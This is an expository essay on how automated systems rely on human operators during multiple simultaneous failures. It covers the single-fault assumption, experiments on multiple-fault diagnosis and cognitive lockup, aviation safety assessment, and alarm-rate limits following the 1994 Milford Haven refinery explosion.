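# What automated systems assume about their human operators when many things fail at once

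## How designs come to depend on a human operator

In supervisory control, a person monitors automation and steps in when needed, instead of controlling the process by hand. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight, as do operators in refineries and nuclear power stations, and the remote staff who help driverless cars that get stuck. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to an analogy with an office in which a manager gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Here a computer does the staff's part. The human plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when the automatic control falls short, and learns from the result.

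The designer of such a system counts on the person to catch what the automation misses. An operator assumption is a claim about what the person will notice, understand or do, on which the design or its safety case (the written argument that the system is safe enough to run) relies. Many of these claims look reasonable for one failure but are much harder to defend when forty alarms sound together, two unrelated things break at once, or a hundred machines need help from one person in the same minute.

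### Why the hardest failures go to the person

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who try to remove the operator because they think people are unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Software can respond to a failure only if someone can specify the response in advance. Sheridan and Hennessy make a similar point about nonroutine situations, where engineers couldn't write down the system's equations or the criteria for good control. In the nuclear plants of their day, electronics triggered the emergency safeguards for extreme abnormalities, while operators did the follow-up and managed less threatening failures alone. Bainbridge adds two other reasons for keeping people. Automating some modes of operation costs more than the product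 justifies, and the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human in it.

The operator is badly placed to deal with these failures. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent a long time monitoring may make the process swing when taking over, and then cannot tell whether the fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. An operator who takes over in an emergency also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process and has little time to form one. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

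Asking operators to watch more closely helps little. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that a plant cannot give the watching to someone less skilled either, because that person would not know what to look for.

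Designers therefore fit alarms. Bainbridge accepts that in a plant with many control loops nobody could get to the right place quickly without them, but she warns that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help". She bases her argument on earlier studies, mostly of process control, rather than on an experiment with operators who face several failures at once. She gives good reasons to expect trouble but does not measure how much there would be.

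### Three situations behind a wall of alarms

An alarm signals a condition that needs the operator's attention or action. A fault is something broken or wrong in the system. Alarms and faults do not match one to one, so a full alarm panel can result from one fault or many.

In a cascade, many failures or alarms follow from one underlying fault, which the operator has to find. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a US accident investigation report, describes two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a false reading from one sensor on each aircraft set off a stall warning, alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings, and automatic nose-down commands. The structure of the automation can hide the underlying fault. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that activities at one level of control tend to be hard to see from another, which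 is efficient in normal operation but makes the state of the system very hard to work out when conditions are abnormal. Bainbridge notes that automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the readings steady until it no longer can, so the first alarm comes late.

When two or more unrelated faults are present at the same time, there is no common cause to find, and the operator has to keep several explanations apart. The main obstacle is the single-fault assumption, which is the tendency of people or diagnostic software to explain all symptoms by one fault.

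Software that compares alarms with a library of single faults can misdiagnose two faults that occur together. Suppose that fault A sets off alarms 1, 2 and 3, and fault B sets off alarms 3, 4 and 5. Together they set off all five, which differs from the pattern for either fault by two alarms. If the library also holds a fault C that sets off alarms 1, 2, 4 and 5, its pattern differs by only one, so the program chooses C and sends the repair crew to a working part.

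*Single Fault Assumption vs. Multiple Faults in Practice*, a guide from the consulting firm Greg Stanley and Associates, covers this weakness and a worse one, fault masking. For example, a car with a partly blocked fuel line never reaches high speed, so engine faults that appear only at high speed stay hidden until someone clears the line. One workaround in the guide is to diagnose faults in sequence, setting aside every symptom that the first diagnosis explains and looking at what remains. A person who can think clearly under pressure can do the same. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes people who instead settle on an early explanation that fits the evidence at the time, then discount or reinterpret later evidence that does not fit.

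A common-cause event is a single outside event, such as a power cut or a storm, that makes many separate machines fail or ask for help together. The cause may be obvious to everyone, but the operator has to divide attention among the machines and may not have enough of it. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles, each vehicle needs two minutes of help once every ten hours. That makes ten requests and twenty minutes of work an hour, so one operator copes easily and is idle two-thirds of the time. If a single event makes all 100 vehicles ask at once, the same operator has 200 minutes of work, and the last vehicle waits more than three hours.

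For the first minute or two, an operator may not know whether the alarms come from a single cascading fault or from several unrelated ones. An operator who looks for a common cause among unrelated faults will settle on an explanation that doesn't fit them. Treating a cascade as a dozen separate problems is also harmful, because the fault driving it will continue while the operator works down the list.

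### Where the assumptions enter a design

Aviation regulators set out in writing how a manufacturer may rely on the crew, so the assumptions are easy to find. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

When a safety analysis relies on the crew to respond to a failure, the FAA wants the manufacturer to verify that the sensors will detect the situation, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to respond successfully and in time. For these checks, the manufacturer may assume that the indicating system is otherwise fully working.

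A less visible assumption about the operator affects the hazard classification, which grades the severity of a failure and so sets how reliable the design must be. The FAA allows a "major" failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in ten million, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. The choice between major and hazardous depends partly on whether the failure would significantly increase the crew's workload or make it so excessive that they could not be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A judgement about the crew can therefore change the permitted failure rate by a factor of a hundred. The NTSB found that a "major" classification on the 737 MAX was based on the assumption that pilots would respond in time.

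Assessing the crew's response also remains a matter of judgement, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew error. If the indications seem recognisable and the workload not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew will act satisfactorily. A calculation of a one-in-a-billion probability can therefore include a human step that is, in effect, treated as certain. The FAA warns that the number of failure conditions may influence how a crew performs, and that individually minor or major failures may be catastrophic in combination. But in its own safety assessment, the manufacturer determines which combinations matter.

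A design that relies on procedures assumes that the right checklist exists and that following it will be enough. Bainbridge doubted that procedures could cover every possibility, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Even a complete set of procedures may not be enough. Woods and Cook report a 1993 study by Fischer, Orasanu and Montalvo in which crews in a simulated flight had a written procedure for each problem they faced, but managing several problems together took work that no single checklist contained. The less effective crews traded one problem for another, did not prepare for what would come next, and were more likely to run out of time.

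Staffing levels are often based on an average workload, as in the fleet of 100 vehicles, and therefore on the assumption that requests for help will be spread out over time. Sheridan and Hennessy treat one supervisor over many automatic subsystems as a proven form of organisation, but they add that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once.

Relying on training means assuming that practice has prepared the operator for something like the real event. A simulator cannot reproduce an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies rather than specific responses. She also saw that operators get daily practice in a plant with frequent alarms. The most successful automated plants, where people rarely need to intervene, may have to spend the most on training.

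The same few assumptions recur in all these parts of a design. The operator will:

- notice that something is wrong;
- understand what it is;
- rank it correctly against everything else that is going on;
- act in time;
- handle each problem independently of the others, as well as if it were the only one.

Designers can check some of these assumptions more easily than others. Bainbridge offered a rough guide for timing. A person can take over if the process can tolerate a delay of several minutes, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The assumption that people handle each problem independently of the others is much harder to spot, because it follows from examining failures one at a time and nobody has to write it down.

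### How often unrelated faults coincide

Examining failures one at a time makes sense if unrelated faults almost never coincide. The FAA lists proven reliability among its techniques for safe design, which makes several independent failures in one flight unlikely, but the agency also tells manufacturers to consider further failures after the first. Designers can calculate whether unrelated faults are that rare in a given system.

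Take a system of *n* components, each of them faulty for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the rest. On average *np* components are faulty at any moment. To get the chance that two or more are faulty, subtract from 1 the chance of no faults and the chance of exactly one:

$$P(\text{two or more}) = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If a system has 1,000 components and each is faulty 1% of the time, about ten are faulty at any moment, and two or more are faulty over 99.9% of the time. If each is faulty 0.001% of the time, the chance that two or more are faulty at once drops to about 1 in 20,000.

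These figures are illustrative, and faster repair alone could account for the gap between them. The fraction of time for which a component is faulty is roughly its repair time divided by the time between its failures. Suppose that every component in both plants fails once in 1,000 days, so that each plant gets one new fault a day. If each repair takes ten days in one plant, each component there is faulty about 1% of the time. If each repair takes a little under a quarter of an hour in the other, the figure is 0.001%.

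Faults still overlap even when repairs are quick. Two or more are present for one minute in every 20,000, or about 26 minutes a year. With a new fault every day, about one in a hundred arrives while an earlier one is still there, so the operators of this well-run plant would face overlapping faults three or four times a year, for a few minutes each time.

Size matters as well. While faults are rare, the chance of two together grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

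| Components | Share of time each is faulty | Average number faulty | Chance of two or more faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | about 1 in 210 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | about 26% |

This fits what Greg Stanley and Associates describe in the control centres of refineries and communication networks, where almost any visitor will see several red messages. They explain that things seldom break at the same instant, but there has usually not been time to fix all the earlier problems. They are drawing on professional experience and give no counts, but we would expect the same from the arithmetic for a large plant with slow repairs.

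The formula assumes that faults are independent. When faults are rare, shared wiring or a shared power supply makes them more likely to coincide than the formula predicts. The FAA warns manufacturers that independence may not exist in practice and asks for specific studies of it. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the whole set counts as a single failure.

An airliner is closer to the plant with quick repairs, because flights are short and mechanics can work between them. Undetected faults are the exception, since they can last for many flights. If such a fault could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, one limit the FAA accepts is that its failure rate multiplied by the time it may stay hidden should not exceed 1/1000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would therefore need a check every 100 hours. If one further failure would then be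 catastrophic, that failure may occur only about once in a million flight hours, which brings the combined probability to the required one in a billion per flight hour.

That limit keeps particular dangerous pairs of faults rare, but it does not cap the number of lesser faults a crew may already be dealing with when a new one occurs. The FAA also lets airliners fly with some equipment known to be inoperative, under precautions and sometimes a time limit.

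## Experiments on diagnosing several faults at once

Unrelated faults can overlap in large systems, so designers need to know how well people cope with them. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested this on students, pilots, astronauts and process operators, mostly in simulators. They have found two kinds of difficulty. Some people make the single-fault assumption and look for one cause when there are two. Others know there are two problems but keep working on the first and neglect the second, which may be more urgent, a tendency psychologists call cognitive lockup.

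### Why a second fault makes diagnosis harder

The number of possible explanations grows quickly when more than one component may have failed. A system of 20 components has 20 possible single faults, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. These counts treat each component as either working or broken. If each one can fail in two different ways, there are 40 single faults, 760 pairs and 9,120 triples.

Most symptoms point to only a few components, so nobody has to go through the whole list. Interactions between faults are a worse problem, because two faults can mask each other or together produce symptoms that neither produces alone.

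A small logic circuit shows how this happens. A one-bit adder takes three binary digits (A, B and a carry C from the previous column) and produces a sum digit and a carry for the next column. It has five gates:

- The first XOR gate outputs 1 if A and B differ.
- The second XOR gate outputs 1 if that result and C differ. This is the sum digit.
- The first AND gate outputs 1 if A and B are both 1.
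- The second AND gate outputs 1 if the first XOR gate's result and C are both 1.
- The OR gate outputs 1 if either AND gate does. This is the carry.

Suppose that both XOR gates break and always output the opposite of what they should. The two errors cancel in the sum digit, which is always correct. But the first XOR gate also feeds the second AND gate, where nothing cancels its error, so the carry is wrong for three of the eight possible inputs.

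| What is broken | Inputs that give a wrong sum | Inputs that give a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| First XOR gate only | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Second XOR gate only | 8 of 8 | none |
| Both XOR gates | none | 3 of 8 |
| Second AND gate only (it inverts the signal from the first XOR gate) | none | the same 3 of 8 |

A technician who tests all eight inputs will find that the sum is always right but the carry is faulty. A single broken AND gate would explain this completely, so the technician replaces that gate, which is healthy, and nothing changes. If the technician next replaces the first XOR gate, which is broken, the sum goes from always right to always wrong. The correct repair looks like a mistake, so a technician who is sure there is only one fault may well take the new gate out again.

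One measurement on the wire between the two XOR gates would settle the diagnosis, but a technician who has not thought of the pair has little reason to make it.

### How software searches for combinations

Diagnostic software can avoid this problem by not assuming how many faults there are. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987), by Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, describes an influential way to do this. Their program uses a model of how each component behaves when healthy to find groups of components that cannot all be healthy, given the observations. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every such group. The program looks for minimal diagnoses, which would no longer meet this requirement if any component were removed.

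In the adder, suppose that A and B are 0 and C is 1. The sum is correctly 1, but the carry is 1 when it should be 0. Given these inputs, a healthy first XOR gate, two healthy AND gates and a healthy OR gate would produce a carry of 0, so those four gates cannot all be healthy. The sum reveals a second group. If the second XOR gate is healthy, the first one must have output 0, and healthy AND and OR gates would then have produced a carry of 0. So the second XOR gate, the two AND gates and the OR gate cannot all be healthy either.

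Four minimal diagnoses cover both groups: the first AND gate, the second AND gate, the OR gate, or both XOR gates together. The true pair, the two XOR gates, is therefore on the list after a single test. If a broken gate misbehaves consistently, the other seven inputs rule out the first AND gate and the OR gate. The program can then recommend measuring the wire between the XOR gates, which best separates the remaining candidates.

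Engineers who test circuits have also had to stop assuming a single fault. Earlier researchers had shown that eight tests are enough for an adder of any length if only one of its cells can be faulty. Cheng and Patel (1987), in *A Minimum Test Set for Multiple Fault Detection in Ripple Carry Adders*, studied the case where more than one cell can be faulty. Lin, Lu and Cheng (2007), in *Multiple-Fault Diagnosis Based On Adaptive Diagnostic Test Pattern Generation*, generate test patterns that are each meant to activate only one suspected fault and carry its effect to one chosen output. The operators of a running refinery can seldom do the same, because they cannot switch suspected faults on and off at will.

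### People who look for one cause

Sanderson, Appeddu and Reising (1992), in *Mental Set and Complexity Effects in the Diagnosis of Simultaneous Faults*, also used a simple binary adder. They trained some people on single faults and others on multiple faults, then gave everyone a multiple fault to diagnose. For half the participants, the two sets of symptoms were easy to separate, and for the other half they interacted, much as in the example above. They wanted to know whether the difficulty came from mental set (a readiness to treat a new problem like earlier ones) or from the complexity of the symptoms.

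Training and complexity each affected whether people found the right diagnosis, how long they took and how hard the work felt, but neither affected the number or range of tests people ran before their final diagnosis. Sanderson and colleagues attributed every failed diagnosis to people not exploring the symptoms far enough to see the evidence they needed, not considering that there might be more than one fault, or both.

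Training on single faults did not change the number of tests people ran. If it had made them stop early, they should have run fewer. It seems more likely that training changed how they interpreted the results. That would limit how much a designer can help operators by giving them more data, although an experiment on a small adder is weak evidence about control rooms.

Patrick, Gregov and colleagues (1999) found a similar pattern in *Analysing operators' diagnostic reasoning during multiple events*. Three senior operations staff from the process industry each worked through one single-fault scenario and two multiple-fault scenarios on a high-fidelity simulator. They correctly diagnosed the single fault in two of three attempts and the multiple faults in none of six.

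The researchers recorded what the staff said aloud, what they did and what state the plant was in, and laid this out on a time line so they could follow each person from one idea to the next. They found that the difficulties arose mainly when the staff had to come up with hypotheses. They speculated that a habit of assuming a single fault had narrowed the range of hypotheses.

Nine attempts by three people cannot establish a failure rate. Even if the type of scenario made no difference, there would be a one in twelve chance that both successes came in the single-fault scenario. The two multiple-fault scenarios may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to the number of faults. The study does show that seniority and a realistic simulator do not guarantee success, so a designer cannot dismiss the adder results as novices' errors. The detailed record of how people reasoned is more useful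 than the score.

### People who stay with the first problem

In the adder, the hard part is realising that there are two faults. Other experimenters removed that difficulty by placing the faults in separate subsystems, to see how people divide their time.

Neville Moray and Ian Rotenberg carried out the classic experiment in 1989. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes how participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic system with four subsystems. One scenario had a single fault. In another, a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before participants could have dealt with the first. They took much longer to turn to the second fault than to the first, which Moray and Rotenberg attributed to limits on how much information a person can process.

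*The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making in ship operation* (Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel, 1994) reports an experiment with 24 second-year students at a maritime institute. The students supervised a ship's navigation, propulsion, electricity and cargo systems, which ran independently. When something deviated, they had to request information, work out the cause and correct it. The experimenters varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem failed. Students dealt with the disturbances one after another and stopped monitoring the other subsystems while they did.

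The journal article that followed in 1996, *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making*, probably covers the same experiment, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. It adds that participants tended not to interrupt their current search to stabilise a newly disturbed subsystem. Stabilising it would have given them more time for diagnosis, so lack of time is a poor explanation for their behaviour. The article also reports large differences between individuals in strategy and reasoning ability.

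Schreuder and Mioch (2011), in *The effect of time pressure and task completion*, measured how often lockup happens when the priorities are clear. Their 46 participants, mostly students and research staff, fought fires on a simulated ship. They put out each fire by asking a few yes-or-no questions about it and then choosing the right action. While they were working on a normal fire, an urgent one broke out, marked by a distinctive symbol. Putting out the urgent fire earned three points, and letting it burn down lost three. The normal fire earned or lost one point. Anyone who finished the normal fire first would lose the urgent one.

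When the urgent fire appeared after one question, participants finished the normal fire first in 11% of scenarios. When it appeared after three questions, with the first task nearly done, they did so in 43%. Those who switched also took longer to do so when the urgent fire appeared later, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 4.1. They had responded to the first fire in only about 1.1 seconds. Time pressure on the first fire made no difference.

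Some of these people may have been making a reasonable bet. The screen showed the time left for the normal fire but not for the urgent one, so a participant with one question left could hope to save both. Schreuder and Mioch acknowledge this incentive in the condition with high time pressure, where switching meant giving up the normal fire, but point out that participants switched just as often without the pressure. That is a fair reply, but it does not show what people would have done if they had known the urgent fire would burn down in 13 seconds.

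Time pressure did not increase cognitive lockup in the fire-fighting experiment, but results from pilots differ. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011) reports an experiment that measured how long 16 pilots in a high-fidelity flight simulator took to start a new high-priority task. Time pressure and a larger number of tasks seemed to make lockup more likely. The two experiments differ in their participants, tasks and measures, so neither refutes the other. Singh (2025), in the review *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, reports the fire-fighting result inconsistently, first saying that time pressure increased lockup and later, correctly, that it had no such effect.

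Writers on lockup often cite Eastern Air Lines flight 401, which crashed in 1972. Its crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear problem and missed the warnings that the aircraft was losing height. Singh argues that this may be a better example of distraction than of lockup, because the crew did not detect the more serious problem. The distinction matters because a more prominent alarm might have helped the crew of flight 401, but it would do little for people who have seen the urgent fire and decide to finish dealing with the other one first.

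### Two faults with and without help

A NASA experiment can be used to check the assumption that people handle each fault as well as if it were the only one. In *Evaluating Fault Management Operations Concepts for Next-Generation Spacecraft* (Hayashi, Ravinder and colleagues, 2009), eight instrument-rated pilots received about twelve hours of training and each flew 14 simulated launches of the Orion spacecraft. Some launches had one malfunction, and others had two independent ones, the second starting 55 to 90 seconds after the first, while the pilot was still busy.

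For half of the launches, the pilots had a warning system modelled on the space shuttle's. A single malfunction could set off a long list of messages, and the pilot had to decide which was closest to the cause. For the other half, software identified the probable cause, and the pilot could open the matching checklist with one click. The researchers graded a launch as failed if the pilot missed a proper checklist or left the switches in the wrong positions.

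| Warning system | Failed with one malfunction | Failed with two |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle-style messages | 3 of 32 | 12 of 24 |
| Automated diagnosis and linked checklists | 3 of 32 | 4 of 24 |

Pilots can be expected to fail more often with two malfunctions than with one, because they have two chances to fail. If the chance of failing on each malfunction were 3 in 32, independently of the other, pilots would fail about 18% of the two-malfunction launches, or roughly four out of 24. They failed 12 with the shuttle-style system. With automated diagnosis they failed four, as expected if the failures were independent.

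That match is partly luck. The same eight pilots flew all the launches, and the two-malfunction scenarios did not simply combine the single-malfunction ones. One scenario appeared twice under different numbers. With automated diagnosis, all four pilots who flew the first copy passed, but three of the four who flew the second copy failed. Results varied so much that the exact rates mean little. The gap between 12 failures and four is harder to attribute to chance, and Hayashi and colleagues found a significant benefit on launches with more than one malfunction.

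Only part of the gain came from better reasoning by the software. On average, automated diagnosis saved about 19 seconds, and automatic retrieval of the checklist, which needed far less software, saved another 20. Pilots also had more attention left for flying. While working on malfunctions, they missed 30 colour changes on the flight display with the shuttle-style system and three with the automated one.

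Pilots did not follow the software blindly. In two of the scenarios, the researchers had altered it so that a faulty switch sensor would lead it to name a nonexistent cause. Pilots still passed seven of the eight launches in those scenarios.

Trained astronauts had similar trouble with the shuttle's real displays. Hayashi and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which crews from the astronaut office failed to recognise 30% of the problems in the busiest scenarios, where several independent malfunctions occurred close together. With redesigned displays, they missed 10%. The crews used the new displays several months after the old ones, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The 30% figure also suggests that the problem persists even with several people in the cockpit who have spent many hours rehearsing malfunctions.

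Software had also helped operators in an earlier nuclear simulation. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built a knowledge-based system that detected faults and inferred their causes and consequences. Operators who had the system were better than a control group at diagnosing malfunctions with multiple causes and malfunctions they had not practised. The researchers had thought the system might do harm, by leaving operators with too little to do or by giving them one more system to understand and check.

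Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, tested two versions of a support tool with 30 maritime students. One version had the student enter the symptoms, and the other supplied the correct action directly. Both gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions when the tool supplied the action directly. In a separate experiment with 39 students, they mixed false alarms with real disturbances. The students took longer to solve problems and again tended to deal with disturbances one at a time.

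### Habit, memory or sensible odds

These failures have three main explanations, and each leads to a different remedy. If the cause is habit, people need different practice. If it is limited memory or attention, the design should reduce what they have to hold in mind. If people are responding sensibly to the rarity of multiple faults, they may need better information about how common such faults are in their own plant.

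Sanderson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that people look for a single cause out of habit, because they created different expectations through training and saw diagnosis change. But their experiment cannot fully separate habit from a reasonable judgment of the odds. Practice on multiple faults breaks people's habit, but it also gives them evidence that multiple faults are common in this task. One way to tell the two apart would be to give people the same practice but tell them different things about how often faults will coincide later.

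How sensible it is to expect a single fault depends on the plant. Suppose a plant has 20 components, and each is faulty one time in a thousand, independently of the rest. When something is wrong, the chance that two or more components have failed is about 1%. An operator there who always looks for one cause will nearly always be right, but the same habit is a bad one in a large plant with slow repairs.

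If a single fault is more likely than several, it can be reasonable to start by assuming one, but not to keep assuming it after the evidence has ruled it out. Those odds also don't explain why the students on the simulated ship were reluctant to stabilise a second subsystem, since a disturbance already on the screen is no longer improbable. The Dutch researchers did vary how often each subsystem failed, but they observed a reluctance to leave a task, which is different from failing to imagine a second cause.

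The best evidence on limits of memory and attention comes from Meike Jipp's *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016). Jipp, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, gave 85 people standard tests of working memory and sustained attention, then had them monitor automated aircraft functions. They reacted more slowly to a second failure than to the first. Those who scored better on the tests generally reacted faster, and their advantage was small for the first failure but larger for the second.

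According to EHS Today's *Multi-Tasking and Working Memory* (2016), the participants were students aged 18 to 39 who watched displays similar to an Airbus A320's, and the autopilot failed before an engine did. The difference between the two failures, as well as their order, could therefore have contributed to the delay. The link with ability is a correlation, so it does not show that exercises to improve working memory would make anyone a safer pilot.

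Other findings are hard to explain by a simple shortage of mental capacity. Schreuder and Mioch review experiments by Meij (2004), who made the first fire more complex to diagnose and saw no increase in lockup. When the benefits of switching clearly outweighed the drawbacks, lockup became less common but did not disappear. They also review a study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman (2006), in which people under very heavy load in shipboard emergencies switched between tasks more often than was ideal.

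Meij concluded that lockup is a biased decision about whether to switch, and the large effect of being nearly finished supports this. Jipp's results suggest that memory and attention affect how quickly a person can switch, which is compatible with Meij's conclusion. Habit and the reasonable expectation that one cause is more likely than two are stronger candidates for explaining why people fail to think of two causes, but the existing experiments do not separate them.

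### Whether training helps

Practice seems to help people with the specific situation they practise. In the fire-fighting experiment, participants showed lockup in 34% of scenarios on their first attempt and 21% on their second. They still found it hard to leave a task that was nearly done, even after losing points for finishing it. The effect of training on the adder suggests that exercises should include multiple faults, so that trainees stop expecting every problem to have one cause. Patrick and colleagues also called for training procedures to counter the habit they suspected.

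None of this shows that training lasts or carries over to combinations of faults the trainee has never met. Kerstholt and Passenier took their support tools away after the students had become used to them. Students who had used the interactive version approached problems in a more structured way than the others but performed no better.

We also can't infer much from these experiments about how well a crew would do. A colleague can take the second fault or question the first explanation, but can also become absorbed in the same problem, as the crew of flight 401 did. *Human processes of control* (Patrick, James and Ahmed, 2006) followed control-room operators and their supervisors together through an unpredicted plant disturbance, which is closer to how a real control room works than one student at a screen. A designer who relies on a crew to share out the faults should test the crew, because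 results from individuals could overestimate or underestimate how well it will do.

Singh recommends scenario-based training, mindfulness exercises and alerts that prompt pilots to switch tasks. The evidence for mindfulness comes mostly from general studies of attention and stress. Singh calls for controlled studies to separate lockup from related problems such as attentional fixation, and for trials in full-flight simulators to validate ways of detecting lockup. Without that research, better displays and diagnostic software have stronger support than any particular training course, although that support comes from small experiments.

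## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and limits on alarm rates

In most of those experiments, people faced only one or two faults. On 24 July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced hundreds of alarms while their screens did not show the most important fault. After the explosion that followed, the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants. An industry association then published limits on how many alarms one operator should get.

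### Five hours of alarms

An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery that morning, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Over the next few hours the staff shut down most of the affected units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the official investigation, lists this attempt to keep the cracker running among the failings.

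During the upset, the control system showed a control valve on the outlet of one vessel as open when it was shut. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare system, which normally carries waste gas to a stack for burning and could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the resulting cloud exploded at 1.23 in the afternoon. The accident injured 26 people, none seriously.

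Staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says that most of the 2,040 alarms were shown as high priority, though many were only informational, and that nothing set the safety-critical ones apart. The operators missed information that could have helped them prevent the explosion.

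A shorter list of alarms might not have saved the plant, because the screens would still have shown an open valve. To find the fault, the operators had to realise that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it, and the control-panel graphics gave them no overview of the process that would have made this obvious. The storm may also have misled them. It had upset several units, so it seemed to explain almost any alarm, including those in the cascade from the blocked vessel.

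HSE's investigators recommended that safety-critical alarms should stand out from other alarms, and that plants should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. They also recommended displays that give an overview of the process, including, where useful, how much material is entering and leaving. They concluded that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm", which applies even to a plant with an excellent alarm system.

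### Where the limits came from

The best-known limits on alarm rates are in Publication 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) first published in 1999. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 cover the same subject. The current edition of the international standard is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

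Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article by two engineers who worked on the experiments described below, gives the figures for one operator as they stood in about 2011:

| | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, alarms per ten minutes | Aim for fewer than 1; 2 is manageable; 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
| During an upset | In the first ten minutes, fewer than 10 is manageable; more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 in any ten minutes |

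Emerson, a control systems supplier, says the long-term maximum in all three documents is 12 alarms an hour, which matches EEMUA's two in ten minutes. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them. ISA-18.2 gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

A plant needs the upset limit as well as the long-term one, because a long-term average can hide a brief flood of alarms. A console that produced 250 alarms in ten minutes, the rate just before the Milford Haven explosion, and none for the rest of the day would average about 10.4 alarms an hour, below the long-term maximum of 12.

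*Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) summarises the survey that HSE commissioned after Milford Haven. The survey found that the refinery's problems were widespread in industry and preventable, and EEMUA based much of its guide on that work. Emerson says the targets in all three documents rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The figures did not start out as measurements of what people can do. Experienced companies probably know roughly what is workable, but they also have to run plants that meet whatever limit they agree on, which could lead them to agree on higher figures.

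Many plants have had trouble meeting even these limits. Chemical Processing cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77, and an HSE study that found five in the same interval. For 95% of the consoles surveyed, the average monthly peak was 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes, well above the rate EEMUA calls hard to cope with.

The problem of too many high-priority alarms has persisted. An undergraduate dissertation by Hills (2016) checked alarm records from two companies against the three documents and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. Hills estimated that the companies could cut their alarm rates by 30% if they repaired, tuned or selectively suppressed particular alarms, which suggests that poor maintenance or badly chosen thresholds caused many of the alarms.

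### How fast people can answer

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to test whether the limits were right. The researchers used a simulated liquid pipeline and compared two displays. One listed alarms in order of arrival and marked their priority by colour. The other grouped them by priority.

In the first study, engineering and construction management students handled one, two, five, ten or twenty alarms in ten minutes. They answered each alarm about equally fast at every rate up to ten. At twenty, they slowed down by a statistically significant amount, but they slowed less when the display grouped alarms by priority. They kept up with the high-priority alarms by letting the low-priority ones wait.

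Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, report the same pattern from an experiment that measured response time, acknowledgement time and accuracy. They recommend no more than one alarm a minute and a display that groups alarms by priority. One alarm a minute is within the standards' limit for an upset, but it is five times the long-term maximum. The students worked for only ten minutes at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether people could keep up that pace through a shift.

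Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, then tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. The operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where alarms began to queue. They still answered high- and medium-priority alarms about as fast as at lower rates, again by giving less time to the low-priority ones.

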